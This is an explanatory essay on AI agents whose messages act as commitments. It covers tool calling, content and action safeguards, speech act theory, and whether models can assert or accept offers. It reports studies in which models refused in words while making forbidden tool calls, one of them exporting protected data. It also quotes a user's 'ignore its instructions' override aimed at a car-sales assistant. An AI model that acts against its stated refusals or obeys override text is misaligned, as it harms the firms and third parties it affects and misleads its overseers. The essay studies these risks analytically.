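# When an AI agent's words are actions: speech acts, consequences and permission

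## What is the difference between an agent's reply and its action?

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. In a chatbot, a person types a question and reads the model's answer. Since about 2023, companies have connected language models to other software, so that what a model writes can send an email, book a flight or change a record in a database. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop so that it can choose and use tools to carry out a task. The word was vague for years, and the programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, stopped avoiding it only when most people seemed to mean roughly this by it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes uses ranging from email triage to cyber espionage.

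Companies mostly govern AI systems with one set of rules for what the system says, such as abuse or instructions for building a weapon, and another for what it does, such as which files it may open and which purchases need a person's approval. These rules work well enough for a chatbot that only talks or a program that only moves files. It is much less clear how to apply them to an agent that answers a firm's mail, because it does nearly everything by writing to someone.

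### Once round the loop

Suppose an assistant handles mail for a small equipment-rental firm. The owner types, "Let the customer know that the digger comes on Friday."

The application, ordinary software that a developer has written around the model, sends the model this request and a list of tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, when to use it and the inputs it takes. A mail tool might look like `send_email(to, body)`, the form that appeared in OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023), which introduced function calling to developers. The list reaches the model as text. OpenAI's current developer guide, *Function calling*, explains that the definitions go into the model's instructions in a syntax the model learned in training.

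The model then writes either prose or a short structured block that names a tool and gives a value for each input, such as the customer's address under `to` and a sentence about Friday under `body`. Writing the block doesn't send the message. The application picks out the block and runs the matching function, which hands the message to a mail server. The application then adds the result (sent, or an error) to the conversation and calls the model again with the whole conversation. The model may now call another tool, or it may end the loop by writing a closing line for the owner.

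Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its guide *How tool use works* that the model "never runs anything on its own". The model can describe sending an email, but a tool has to send it.

A *reply* is text that goes only to the person using the agent. A *tool call* is structured output that software around the model carries out. An *outgoing message* is text that the agent sends to anyone or anything other than its user. The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent works for, here the firm, and a *third party* is anyone else the agent affects. Most outgoing messages are sent by tool call, but many tool calls, such as one that deletes a file, send no message.

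A reply and a tool call are both text from the same model, but the surrounding software turns the tool call into an action. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes how this works. Each message can have a recipient field that controls how the application handles it. If the field names a tool, the content goes to that tool; otherwise it ordinarily goes to the person in the conversation.

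The sorting can fail. *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a post on the forum of the agent toolkit LangChain, describes a failure that a developer met while building an agent on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Short jobs ran fine. On jobs that needed five or more tool calls, the model would at some point produce a raw tool call that the software did not recognise, although earlier calls in the same run had gone through. The software took this call for the final answer and ended the run. This is one person's bug report, but it shows how an intended action can become a reply when a parser misses it.

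An ordinary reply can also trigger an action if a developer's code searches the model's prose for a decision. Anthropic advises developers against writing such code and tells them to define a tool for the decision instead.

Safeguards go between the writing of a tool call and its execution. An *action control* is a check that an output must pass before it takes effect: a permission rule, an approval, a limit or a block. When the developer's own code runs the tool, the developer can add any check before it runs. Anthropic's servers run some tools, such as web search, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's application learns of it. A developer who objects to that has to leave the tool off the agent's list of tools.

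### Why there are two kinds of safeguard

The rules on content came first because early products produced only text. In August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared, *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced a free service that checks whether a text is sexual, hateful or violent, or promotes self-harm. The service was meant to reduce the chance of products "saying" the wrong thing (quotation marks in the original). OpenAI still offers it, now for images as well, and suggests that developers use the results to filter content, send a request to a human reviewer or act against an account.

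Some people thought that restricting AI systems to text was itself a safeguard. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #1*, from 2023, recalls a prominent proposal to keep advanced systems in a "box" by letting them produce only written text. The proposal is based on the idea that words on a screen do nothing until a person reads them and decides to act.

A language model by itself can only emit text, OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins*, and another process has to carry out any instructions in that text. Plugins took on that role in March 2023, when OpenAI began to attach outside services to its chatbot. Testers whom OpenAI had asked to attack the system found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent and spam emails. OpenAI's own browsing plugin could therefore fetch pages but not submit forms. The Center for AI Safety complained that plugins contradicted the idea of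 keeping an AI in a box, isolated from the outside world, and noted that about a week later Anthropic had connected its model to Zapier, a service that can act in more than 5,000 applications.

So a second set of rules grew up around tools, using vocabulary from computer security. When OpenAI opened tool calls to all developers in June 2023, it advised them to have the user confirm any step with "real-world impact", such as sending an email, posting online or making a purchase. The first two are ways of writing to people, so communication counted as an action from the start when it went through a tool.

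The *Model Spec* keeps to this approach. In it OpenAI lists "sending emails" as a single kind of side effect, next to spending money and deleting files. An agent should work within an agreed scope, which fixes the tools it may use, the money it may spend and the points at which it must stop and ask. OpenAI compares this to the principle of least privilege, the security rule that a program should have only the access its job requires. The same document also holds rules about content, so both kinds of safeguard apply to one model. (OpenAI revised it in August 2026. The main changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises and candour about a model's limits.)

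OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives the example of a user who is having trouble with a peer. The assistant may reply with a suggestion of what to tell the peer, but it must never message the peer on its own initiative, even if the wording would be identical.

A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests in conversation may still carry them out with tools. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested this in *Mind the GAP* on six frontier models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave the models mock tools in six regulated fields and made requests that a model ought to refuse. In one pharmaceutical case, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols while calling the tools that fetched and exported the protected data. Even when the models were instructed to check authorisation before every call, 219 such cases remained, with some from each of the six models.

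The scoring makes these cases look slightly stranger than they are. Cartagena and Teixeira judged the text only after the last tool call, so a model that opened the patient records and then declined to pass them on counts as both refusing and acting, but it did still open the records. They also tested software that blocks forbidden calls. This reduced leaks of personal information, but the models attempted forbidden calls as often as before, so the protection came entirely from the block.

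*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between reply and action differently. The researchers gave five open models 384 harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with tools available, and counted only the requests that a model had refused in chat. Under ordinary prompting, between 10% and 52% of those led to an unsafe tool call. Qwen3-14B had the highest rate, and it had refused three quarters of the requests in chat. Command R 7B had the lowest, but this is less reassuring than it looks because the model called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

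Some of the gap may come from wording, because the tool versions of the requests named particular tools and the chat versions did not. The five models are also well behind the best ones now available. But the two studies found similar patterns using different models and measures, so it seems safe to conclude that training a model to refuse in words is no substitute for a check on its tool calls. The studies don't settle whether an email counts as a reply or an action, because the actions they forbid are mostly things like opening records, placing trades and changing grades, which are clearly not speech.

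### Six outputs from one mail assistant

Back at the rental firm, suppose that the assistant produces six outputs in a morning. The tool names are invented but typical.

| | Output | How it leaves the model | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | A summary of the morning's mail | Reply | The owner |
| (b) | A draft email, saved unsent | `save_draft` | Nobody yet |
| (c) | An email telling a customer that delivery is on Friday | `send_email` | A customer |
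| (d) | An email accepting a supplier's price of $4,800 | `send_email` | A supplier |
| (e) | A post saying that a rival's machine failed a safety inspection | `publish_post` | The public |
| (f) | A message asking another firm's agent to cancel an order | `send_email` | Software at another firm |

A 2022-style content filter lets all six through because none is sexual, hateful or violent, and none promotes self-harm. The post about the rival could do that firm real damage if it is false, but the filter does not check for falsehood.

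A rule about tools works better, up to a point. It separates the summary from the emails, and it separates a saved draft from a sent message. The second distinction matters because if (b) is a draft of (d), the two have identical wording, but only sending (d) accepts anything.

A rule based only on which tool the agent calls can't distinguish (c) from (d), because both call `send_email` with an address and a few lines of text. But (c) gives a customer information (and perhaps a promise, if the customer relies on it to hire a crew for Friday), while (d) closes a deal. This creates a *commitment*, an obligation that one party owes another because of a promise, an offer or an acceptance. Philosophers have a theory of how saying something can amount to doing something, and an acceptance like (d) is a standard case.

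If the firm requires approval for every call to `send_email`, the owner has to approve each delivery notice. OpenAI warns that repeatedly confirming trivial steps can get users into the habit of approving automatically, so the owner may approve the $4,800 acceptance without reading it. If the firm instead lets the tool run without approval, the delivery notices go out on time, but the acceptance also goes out before anyone at the firm has read it.

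A spending limit doesn't obviously help either. If the assistant had bought the goods through a purchasing tool, the price would have its own field, and code could compare it with a limit of, say, $1,000, but in an email the price is part of a sentence. No money moves when the email is sent, so there is no spending to check against the limit until the invoice comes.

The developer could split the tool, replacing `send_email` with a `send_delivery_notice` tool that takes an order number and a date, and an `accept_quote` tool that takes a supplier and an amount. A rule based on the tool's name would then distinguish (c) from (d). This is a good idea where the firm's messages are few and predictable. But it works only if the assistant has no other way to send free text outside the firm, because it could accept a price in any such message. The owner presumably wanted an assistant that could write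 any email the business needs.

Message (f) raises a further difficulty because the email does not itself cancel the order. Whether the order is cancelled depends on what the other firm's agent does after reading the email, and the rental firm's software cannot control that.

A reply can be unsafe even when the agent calls no tools. The *Model Spec* gives the example of a sales assistant for a car dealer. A user tells it to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, and OpenAI marks a response that offers the car at that price as a violation. The offer is a plain reply, but the person reading it is a customer and the assistant's principal is the dealer. A check on tools alone would miss it because the exchange contains no tool call.

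This raises two questions. The first is whether the division between what an agent says and what it does still holds when the agent works by writing to people and to other machines. The second is which of its outputs should need permission before they take effect. The second question needs an answer even if the division does not hold, since the owner of the rental firm still has to choose a setting for `send_email`.

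## How can saying something be doing something?

When the rental firm's assistant emails a supplier to accept a price of $4,800, the firm has bought something, even though the assistant has only written and sent a sentence. The usual explanation comes from the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who presented it in lectures at Harvard in 1955.

In *How to Do Things with Words*, Austin (1962) objected that philosophers had assumed statements only describe the world. He collected sentences that look like statements but are used to do something else. A groom says "I do" at the altar, someone smashes a bottle against a ship and says "I name this ship the *Queen Elizabeth*", and a will contains the words "I give and bequeath my watch to my brother". Each person is performing an act rather than reporting one. In the right circumstances, the groom marries by saying the words, and it would be odd to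 reply that what he said was false. Austin called such utterances *performatives* and contrasted them with *constatives*, which state facts and are true or false.

Lawyers already had a similar distinction. A deed of sale has recitals, which give the background, and operative clauses, which transfer the property. Austin had also heard that American courts usually exclude second-hand reports of what somebody said but will admit a report of a performative, because they treat it as evidence of what the person did.

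A person who says "I promise" without meaning to keep the promise has still made one. Austin rejected the view that the real promise happens in the mind and the words only report it. In Greek tragedy, Hippolytus pleads that his tongue swore an oath but his heart did not. If that were a good defence, a bigamist or a gambler who won't pay up could use it too.

### How a speech act goes wrong

A performative can fail, though it can't be false. Austin listed six conditions for success, which later writers call *felicity conditions*. There must be an accepted procedure for the act, and the people and circumstances must be right for it. Everyone involved must carry out the procedure correctly and completely. If the procedure is meant for people with certain thoughts or intentions, the participants must have them and behave accordingly afterwards.

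If one of the first four conditions fails, the act *misfires*, meaning it is not performed at all. A passer-by who breaks the bottle and calls the ship the *Mr. Stalin* has not named it, because nobody appointed him to do so. Similarly, no bet is made if nobody takes it up. If one of the last two conditions fails, the act is performed but flawed, as with the insincere promise, and this is called an *abuse*.

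A void act can still do harm. The bigamist's second wedding doesn't create a marriage, but it is still a crime. Similarly, if the assistant had no authority to accept the supplier's price, the acceptance might turn out to be void, but by then the supplier might already have loaded the lorry.

Speech acts also depend on the audience. Nobody can warn people who don't hear the warning or don't understand it as one. Austin called this understanding *uptake*. It doesn't require agreement, since a person who understands a warning and ignores it has still been warned. Some acts need acceptance as well as uptake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example of a $100 bet on an election, which misfires unless the other person accepts it.

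Austin left words spoken by an actor on stage or used in a poem out of his account, because the speaker isn't using them seriously. Similarly, if a developer tests the mail assistant with an invented supplier and a mail server that doesn't deliver anything, the email accepting $4,800 doesn't count as an acceptance, even though the model may have produced exactly the text it would send to a real supplier.

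### From two kinds of sentence to three kinds of act

Austin first contrasted performatives with constatives, then spent much of the book undermining the distinction. He found that statements fail in the same ways as performatives. "John's children are all bald" is void if John has no children, much as a sale is void if the seller doesn't own the goods. "The cat is on the mat, but I don't believe it is" has the same fault as "I promise, but I don't intend to". A person who hasn't looked into the next room is in no position to state that there are fifty people in it, just as some people are in no position to give orders.

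Performatives also have to fit the facts. If the bull is asleep, "I warn you that the bull is about to charge" is still a warning, but a mistaken one.

Austin also couldn't find a test in grammar or vocabulary. The word "hereby" is a useful sign of a performative, but many performatives don't contain it. "Turn right" can be an order, and a jury can convict with the single word "Guilty". "There is a bull in the field" may be a warning or just a description. "I state that he did not do it" has the form of a performative but is still true or false. Austin concluded that stating is itself an act, just as warning and promising are. It also commits the speaker, who can't consistently deny what follows from the statement.

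So Austin replaced the two kinds of sentence with three kinds of act, which a speaker can perform with a single utterance. The *locutionary act* is saying something with a certain meaning. The *illocutionary act* is what the speaker does in saying it, such as protesting, ordering or promising. The *perlocutionary act* is what the speaker brings about by saying it. In one of Austin's examples, a man says "You can't do that". His protest is the illocutionary act, and stopping the other person, or merely annoying them, would be a perlocutionary act.

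A rough test for the second kind is whether the speaker can perform the act by announcing it. A speaker can warn someone by saying "I warn you that", but can't convince someone by saying "I convince you that", because convincing depends on what happens in the hearer. Austin admitted that such tests are slippery.

Austin counted some effects of speech as part of the illocutionary act itself. A promise creates an obligation, and a ship has a new name once someone has properly named it. These effects hold by convention, and nothing further has to happen in the world. *Perlocutionary effects* are ordinary consequences, which may fail to occur or may surprise the speaker. Austin imagines someone who tries to warn a person and only alarms him. When the supplier reads the assistant's acceptance, the firm is already committed to the price. The supplier may then turn away another buyer, which would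 be a perlocutionary effect.

### What it takes to make a promise

In *What is a Speech Act?*, Austin's student Searle (1965) tried to state exactly what must be true for someone to make a sincere promise, one kind of speech act, and found nine conditions. Suppose the owner of the rental firm tells a customer, "I promise to deliver the digger on Friday."

1. *Normal communication is possible.* Both people know the language and what they are doing, and neither is acting in a play, joking or speaking under threat.
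2. *The speaker expresses a definite content*, here that the owner will deliver the digger on Friday.
3. *The content is a future act by the speaker.* Nobody can promise to have done something, or promise that another person will do something, though the owner can promise to see to it that a driver comes.
4. *The hearer wants the act done, and the speaker believes this.* Otherwise the utterance is more like a threat. A teacher who "promises" to fail a lazy student is giving a warning.
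5. *It isn't obvious to both that the speaker would do it anyway.* A happily married man who promises not to leave his wife in the next week will probably worry her.
6. *The speaker intends to do it.* Searle calls this the sincerity condition.
7. *The speaker intends the words to create an obligation to do it.* This is the essential condition, which sets promises and vows apart from other speech acts.
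8. *The speaker intends the hearer to believe that conditions 6 and 7 hold*, by recognising that the speaker wants to produce this belief. The hearer is supposed to recognise it from what such a sentence is conventionally used for.
9. *The sentence is one that the rules of the language reserve for these conditions.*

The last two rule out a trick Searle describes. An American soldier captured by Italians recites the only line of German he knows, a line of poetry about lemon trees, hoping they will take him for a German officer. He wants them to think he is telling them that he is a German officer, but he isn't telling them that, because the words don't mean it.

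Searle weakened the sixth condition to cover insincere promises. The speaker need not intend to do the act but must take responsibility for intending it, which is why "I promise to do it but I don't intend to" sounds absurd. Even after this change, conditions 4 to 8 all concern somebody's state of mind, so it is unclear whether a language model can meet them.

Searle explains how words can create an obligation by asking how a touchdown can create six points. Some rules, such as table manners, regulate things people would do anyway, while others create the activity they govern. Without the rules of football, there would be no touchdowns. Under rules of this second kind, one thing counts as another. Crossing the goal line with the ball counts as scoring six points, and saying "I promise" under the right conditions counts as taking on an obligation.

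An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* describes the philosopher P. F. Strawson's objection to the view that speech acts rest on conventions in this way. A person can entreat someone by kneeling, raising both arms and saying "I entreat you", but can also do it without following any set procedure. Strawson compared thinking otherwise to thinking that every love affair must follow the plot of a medieval romance. On his view, hearers mostly work out what a speaker is doing by recognising the speaker's intentions, and conventions govern special cases such as excommunication.

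If Strawson's objection is right, a filter that searches outgoing mail for phrases like "we promise" or "we accept" will miss many promises and acceptances. Austin would probably have agreed about the filter, since he noted that you can't tell from the words alone whether "I shall be there" is a promise.

### Searle's five classes

Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, thought there were only five basic kinds of illocutionary act. He sorted them partly by *direction of fit*, meaning whether the words are supposed to match the world or the other way around.

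He borrowed an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with a shopping list from his wife, while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. The two lists end up identical, but suppose both say "bacon" and the man actually picked up pork chops. The detective can fix his mistake by correcting his list, but the shopper can't fix his by changing "bacon" to "pork chops", because his shopping was supposed to match the list.

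*Assertives*, which Searle's paper calls "representatives", commit the speaker to something being true. They include statements and predictions, and their words are supposed to fit the world.

*Directives* are attempts to get the hearer to do something, from begging to ordering. *Commissives*, such as promises, commit the speaker to doing something. In both classes the world is supposed to fit the words. Searle wanted to merge the two but couldn't see how, because a promise isn't a request to oneself and a request doesn't necessarily oblige the hearer to do anything.

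*Expressives*, such as thanks and apologies, express a feeling about something the speaker assumes is true. They have no direction of fit. Someone who apologises for stepping on your toe isn't telling you that it happened or trying to make it happen.

*Declarations* make something true by saying that it is, as "You're fired" does when an employer says it. A successful declaration has both directions of fit, because it changes the world to match its words and so also describes the world correctly.

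The table assigns the six outputs from the rental firm to these classes, with the firm treated as the speaker. Whether the act belongs to the firm, the assistant or nobody is a separate question.

| | Output | Class | What it does in being sent | What it may bring about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Summary of the mail for the owner | Assertive | Reports what the mail contains | The owner skips the originals and misses a complaint |
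| (b) | Draft acceptance, saved unsent | None yet | Nothing, as it has not gone to the supplier | The owner reads it and sends it |
| (c) | Notice that delivery is on Friday | Assertive, perhaps also commissive | Informs the customer, and may promise delivery | The customer hires a crew for Friday |
| (d) | Acceptance of the $4,800 price | Commissive | Commits the firm to buying at that price | The supplier ships the goods and turns away another buyer |
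| (e) | Post about a rival's failed inspection | Assertive | Accuses the rival in public | The rival loses customers, or sues |
| (f) | Request to cancel an order | Directive | Asks the other firm's agent to cancel | The agent cancels the order, or cancels the wrong one |

The table names the difference between (c) and (d), which a rule based on `send_email` could not detect. It also shows that the difference isn't always sharp. Searle allows that one utterance can belong to two classes, and whether the delivery notice is a promise depends on how the firm and the customer can reasonably interpret it.

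But the classes are a poor guide to risk. The summary and the post about the rival are both assertives, yet a mistake in the summary may waste ten minutes of the owner's time, while a mistake in the post could damage another business. None of the six is an expressive or a declaration. An apology for a late delivery would be an expressive, and a notice ending a customer's rental contract would be a declaration if the contract lets the firm end it by notice.

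### Why a form can bind when a draft does not

Searle points out that a person needs only the rules of language to promise to come and visit, but almost every declaration also needs an institution, such as the law, private property, a church or a state. Anyone can say "You're fired", but the words end a job only if the institution of employment exists and the speaker holds the right position in it. Searle's main exceptions are declarations about language itself, such as "I define", though he also includes God's "Let there be light".

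Some declarations also make a factual claim. When a baseball umpire calls a player out, the call may be mistaken, but if it survives any appeal, the player is still out. Searle thinks institutions need authorities with this power because an argument about the facts has to end before the next step can be taken. A benefits office that let software issue its decisions would give the software this power. A wrongful denial would then be worse than an ordinary false statement, because the claimant would lose the benefit until somebody overturned the decision.

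Formal submissions work in a similar way. Suppose the rental firm has asked the local council for permission to close a road, and the assistant writes, "The firm withdraws its application." The sentence has no effect in a saved draft. If the assistant submits it through the council's online form from the firm's account, the application may be withdrawn, because the council's procedure counts such an entry as a withdrawal. Similarly, an X counts as a vote when it is marked on a ballot paper in a polling station on election day, but not when it is marked on a notepad at home.

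The draft doesn't meet Austin's conditions because the firm has not completed the procedure and the council has received nothing to understand. Austin also observed that writing isn't tied to its author the way speech is, which is why people sign documents. On a website, the login often serves as the signature.

Intending to perform a speech act is not enough to perform it, even if everyone knows about the intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a dying uncle whose family can all see that he is trying to leave his fortune to his nephew. If he dies before he gets the words out, the nephew inherits nothing.

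An institution usually accepts declarations and filings only through particular channels, so a developer can require approval before an agent uses the tool that submits them. Promises are harder to catch this way because any email can contain one.

### Messages with the act written on them

If software can't reliably tell whether a sentence is a request or a promise, the sender could label it. Computer scientists tried this long before language models existed. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores argued that people in organisations coordinate their work largely by making requests and promises, and that computers should help them keep track of these. A company that Flores founded sold a mail program called the Coordinator, in which users labelled a message as, for example, a request or an offer, so that the program could show them which requests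 still needed an answer. Critics complained that the labels forced people to be explicit when they had good reasons to be vague.

Programs have less need than people to be vague in the messages they send each other. Vidal writes in *Speech Act Theory*, a slide from a talk on software agents, that speech acts change the world in a way analogous to physical actions. A program that can plan a sequence of physical steps might therefore include messages in its plan, such as "ask the supplier".

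In the early 1990s a research effort with American defence funding produced KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language. Later in the decade a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, produced a successor, FIPA ACL (the letters stand for "agent communication language"). Both separate the kind of act from its content, as Searle did when he pointed out that "Will John leave the room?" and "John, leave the room!" share a content and differ in what the speaker does with it. Slightly simplified, the rental firm's message (f) would look like this in FIPA ACL:

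```
(request
  :sender      rental-firm-agent
  :receiver    supplier-agent
  :content     "cancel order 4471"
  :reply-with  cancellation-1)
```

The first word names the illocutionary act, and the rest identifies the speaker, the addressee and the subject. FIPA ACL has a separate label, `accept-proposal`, for accepting an offer. If the rental firm did all its business through messages like these, a simple program could let every `inform` through and hold every `accept-proposal` until the owner approved it, which would solve the problem of (c) and (d).

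The labels were hard to define. FIPA defined them by the sender's mental states, much as Searle had done for promises. An agent that sent an `inform` was supposed to believe the content and to intend the receiver to believe it too. In the late 1990s the computer scientist Munindar Singh and others objected that no outsider can look inside an agent to check its beliefs, especially when another company wrote it. An agent could therefore break the standard with every message and nobody could prove it. Singh proposed defining the messages by the commitments they create between the parties, which anyone with a record of the messages could track.

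The labels also depend on the sender's honesty and competence. An agent can label a message `inform` but write in it, "We accept your price of $4,800." A program that reads only the label would let the message through, and the supplier might well read it as an acceptance and ship the goods. Ordinary email has no such labels, so the reader has to judge what kind of act the agent is performing.

### What the theory leaves to decide

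As Austin argued, speaking is a way of acting. An email can commit the firm to a price, for example, without any further physical event, so it shouldn't be exempt from controls just because it is only words.

But this applies to all serious speech. If stating something is an act, so is sending the owner a summary or thanking a customer. A rule that required permission for every act would stop the assistant from saying anything, so the owner needs another way to decide which messages need permission. Austin thought each kind of act needed its own account of when it is in order and what makes it right or wrong, but he wasn't trying to work out which acts someone should check in advance.

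The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some speech acts, unlike a punch, can be taken back, since a speaker can withdraw a claim and can be released from a promise if the other person agrees. Taking the act back ends the commitment but doesn't undo the consequences. The rental firm can retract its post about the rival's machine on Wednesday, but customers who read it on Monday may already have cancelled their orders.

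## Can a language model perform a speech act, and whose act is it?

A supplier who reads the assistant's email accepting the $4,800 price will naturally think that the rental firm has accepted. But the owner may have been asleep when the assistant sent it and may never have seen the quote. A language model wrote the email, and it isn't obvious that a language model can accept anything. Perhaps the assistant accepted the price, perhaps the firm accepted it through the assistant, or perhaps nobody did.

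Philosophers have argued mostly about assertion, the act of stating that something is true. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, warn that even if chatbots can assert, they may not be able to perform every other kind of speech act. An acceptance creates an obligation, so an argument about statements may not apply to the supplier's email.

### The case for the assistant as speaker

Williams and Bayne give three reasons to take machine assertion seriously. First, people use chatbots largely because the answers are informative often enough, so the purpose of the answers is arguably to inform. Second, a chatbot seems to do different things with text. People complain if it invents a court case in a legal memo, but not if it invents one in a short story, which suggests that they take only the memo to be stating facts. Third, unlike a talking clock, a chatbot can defend a statement,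 give reasons for it and withdraw it when someone shows that it is wrong.

The philosophers Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller require much less. In a passage quoted in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025), they ask why an airport announcement should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer produces the same words over the same loudspeaker. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way. Freiman and Miller call the computer's version a *quasi-assertion*. Roughly, a machine makes one if its designers built it to produce output that strikes people much as human testimony does, and if the output meets a similar standard, such as being reliably true. The definition doesn't mention belief or intention. Williams and Bayne point out that Freiman and Miller count even the date stamp on a photograph as a quasi-assertion.

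Quasi-assertion suits the delivery notice, output (c). If the assistant takes the date from the firm's calendar and the calendar is right, the customer learns that the digger is coming on Friday, whatever happens inside the model. Quasi-assertion doesn't suit the acceptance, output (d), because the supplier wants somebody to owe the $4,800, as well as a reliable sign that it will arrive.

### What a model may lack

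The usual objection is that a model lacks the right states of mind. Williams and Bayne imagine ants that happen to trace in the sand a true sentence about the capital of Chad. The ants haven't told anyone anything, because they didn't intend to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words need certain intentions behind them to have a literal meaning, and that language models can't plausibly have those intentions. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can’t Perform Speech Acts*, starts from the claim that models can't learn or understand causal relations. On Tiehen's view, performing speech acts requires understanding other minds, which in turn requires understanding causes.

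Williams and Bayne reply to objections like these that understanding, belief and intention come in degrees. They cite an experiment on two LLaMA models in which researchers found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. When the researchers shifted this activity, the models treated false statements as true. Other researchers found internal states that work a little like intentions, because triggering one makes the model perform a task such as translating into Spanish.

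Williams and Bayne compare chatbots to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. She may not be fully asserting that she went to the zoo, but she is on the way to doing so. They call this *proto-assertion* and think chatbots do something similar, though they don't claim that chatbots are like toddlers in other respects.

This is a sensible account of statements, but it doesn't help with acceptances, because a supplier can't tell whether to load the lorry if an offer has been accepted only to a degree. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, whom Williams and Bayne quote as opponents, doubt that anything can be a speech act to a degree, and they give promising and betting as examples. Their doubt seems better justified for those acts than for assertion.

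In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that to make an assertion, a speaker must be open to sanction by the people it deals with. As Williams and Bayne explain the view, listeners must keep track of the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to this, and losing credibility must be bad for the speaker. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough reports, it cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to criticism, but it has nothing to lose if people stop trusting it. They think current language models are in the same position because the models have no interests of their own.

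A higher score on reasoning tests wouldn't by itself answer this objection. The objection is also more serious for acceptances than for statements. If the firm doesn't pay, the supplier can pursue the firm, but the assistant has no money or business to lose.

People who cooperate in a conversation take each other's goals into account. Almotahari calls this *discursive respect* and argues that anyone who receives it ought to return it. You owe someone an explanation if you walk away while they are in the middle of a sentence, but you don't owe a chatbot anything if you close the browser tab while it is answering. Almotahari infers that the chatbot had no such respect for you, and so can't assert things in the way people do.

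It isn't clear that this follows. A model might give great weight to a user's goals and still be owed nothing, because rudeness can't hurt it. Almotahari answers that whatever fails to create the obligation isn't the relevant kind of respect, but a defender of machine assertion could reasonably ask why listeners need that kind. The argument is also about passing on knowledge in a shared inquiry, so it may not extend to acts like agreeing on a price, which two firms can do without much regard for each other.

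### Speaking for someone else

If the assistant can't owe the money, the firm is the obvious candidate. Williams and Bayne retell an example from the philosopher Philip Nickel, in which a father sends his eight-year-old daughter to the shop for a bag of flour. She says the words, but he makes the request. Philosophers call this speaking by *proxy*. Green and Michel apply the same idea to a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and takes responsibility for them.

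Williams and Bayne object that a general-purpose chatbot usually has no principal whose statement it could pass on. The objection is fair when someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Chad, but the rental firm's assistant does have a principal, and its emails come from the firm's address.

Their other objection, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn, is harder to answer. A person who reads out a script only passes on someone else's words, but a representative who is free to choose what to say also makes assertions about what the principal thinks, and so needs the capacities that are in dispute. Human go-betweens range from the first kind to the second, and the assistant can resemble several of them within a short time.

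When an interpreter says "I accept" in a negotiation, the buyer is accepting, because the interpreter is only translating what the buyer just said. An AI assistant does much the same job if its owner types, "Tell them yes to the $4,800", and anyone can check its email against that instruction. But if the owner only typed, "Deal with the suppliers this morning", the owner hasn't decided to accept any particular offer, so there is no such decision to check the email against.

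A ghostwriter composes the words, and the client adopts them by approving the text. The comparison fits the saved draft (b) if the owner reads and sends it. It doesn't fit an acceptance that the assistant sends by itself, because nobody at the firm has adopted the words before the supplier reads them.

A secretary who answers routine letters is a closer match, because the firm has given the secretary general authority and doesn't read every letter. But a secretary usually knows which letters aren't routine, and can be held responsible for overstepping. If the AI assistant oversteps, no second person can explain what happened. Spokespeople have even more freedom, and outsiders rely on them because an organisation has publicly given them the job. They also have a reputation to protect, which Butlin and Viebahn think a model lacks.

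So the same email can have a different author depending on what the owner did beforehand. The owner doesn't need to have considered this particular purchase. A drinks company sells each can from its vending machine, even though nobody there decides on the individual sale, because it set up the machine to sell cans to anyone who pays. A firm that connects an assistant to its mail has also made a general decision. The scope of that decision is harder to work out, because a vending machine can only sell what is in it, while an assistant with `send_email` can agree to almost anything.

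In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that the proxy account fails for more sophisticated assistants. Löhr imagines a future version of Amazon's Alexa that keeps learning from its user. If it wrongly says that the sun is shining, demanding an apology from Amazon would be odd, because Amazon sold the device on the understanding that it would make mistakes while it learned. The same goes if it promises to order a product and then doesn't. Somebody ought to be answerable for a broken promise, but neither Amazon nor its engineers controlled what the device said. Löhr concludes that people must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or accept that chatbots don't really speak, and prefers the first.

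The example shows that a company may not be to blame for every mistake its product makes, but it doesn't quite show that the chatbot is to blame instead. Löhr also makes an exception for shopping. Someone who orders chocolate through Alexa has a contract with Amazon, and if socks arrive, Amazon owes the apology. Accepting the supplier's price is also a purchase, with the assistant acting for the buyer. So even on Löhr's view, the firm has accepted the price, at least if it had allowed the assistant to buy things.

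### If nobody speaks

If the firm never gave the assistant this authority, and a model can't accept anything on its own behalf, then no one has accepted the supplier's offer, much as if the email had been forged.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, offers a milder version of the view that nobody speaks. On this account, people who talk to a chatbot are playing a game of make-believe with the chatbot as a prop, as children do when they use a cardboard box as a fire engine. Williams and Bayne object that this leaves no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator. A more practical problem is that a supplier who receives an agent's email may not know that a machine wrote it. The supplier would then be mistaken, and it would be strange to call that pretending.

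### Counting speech acts in a game of deception

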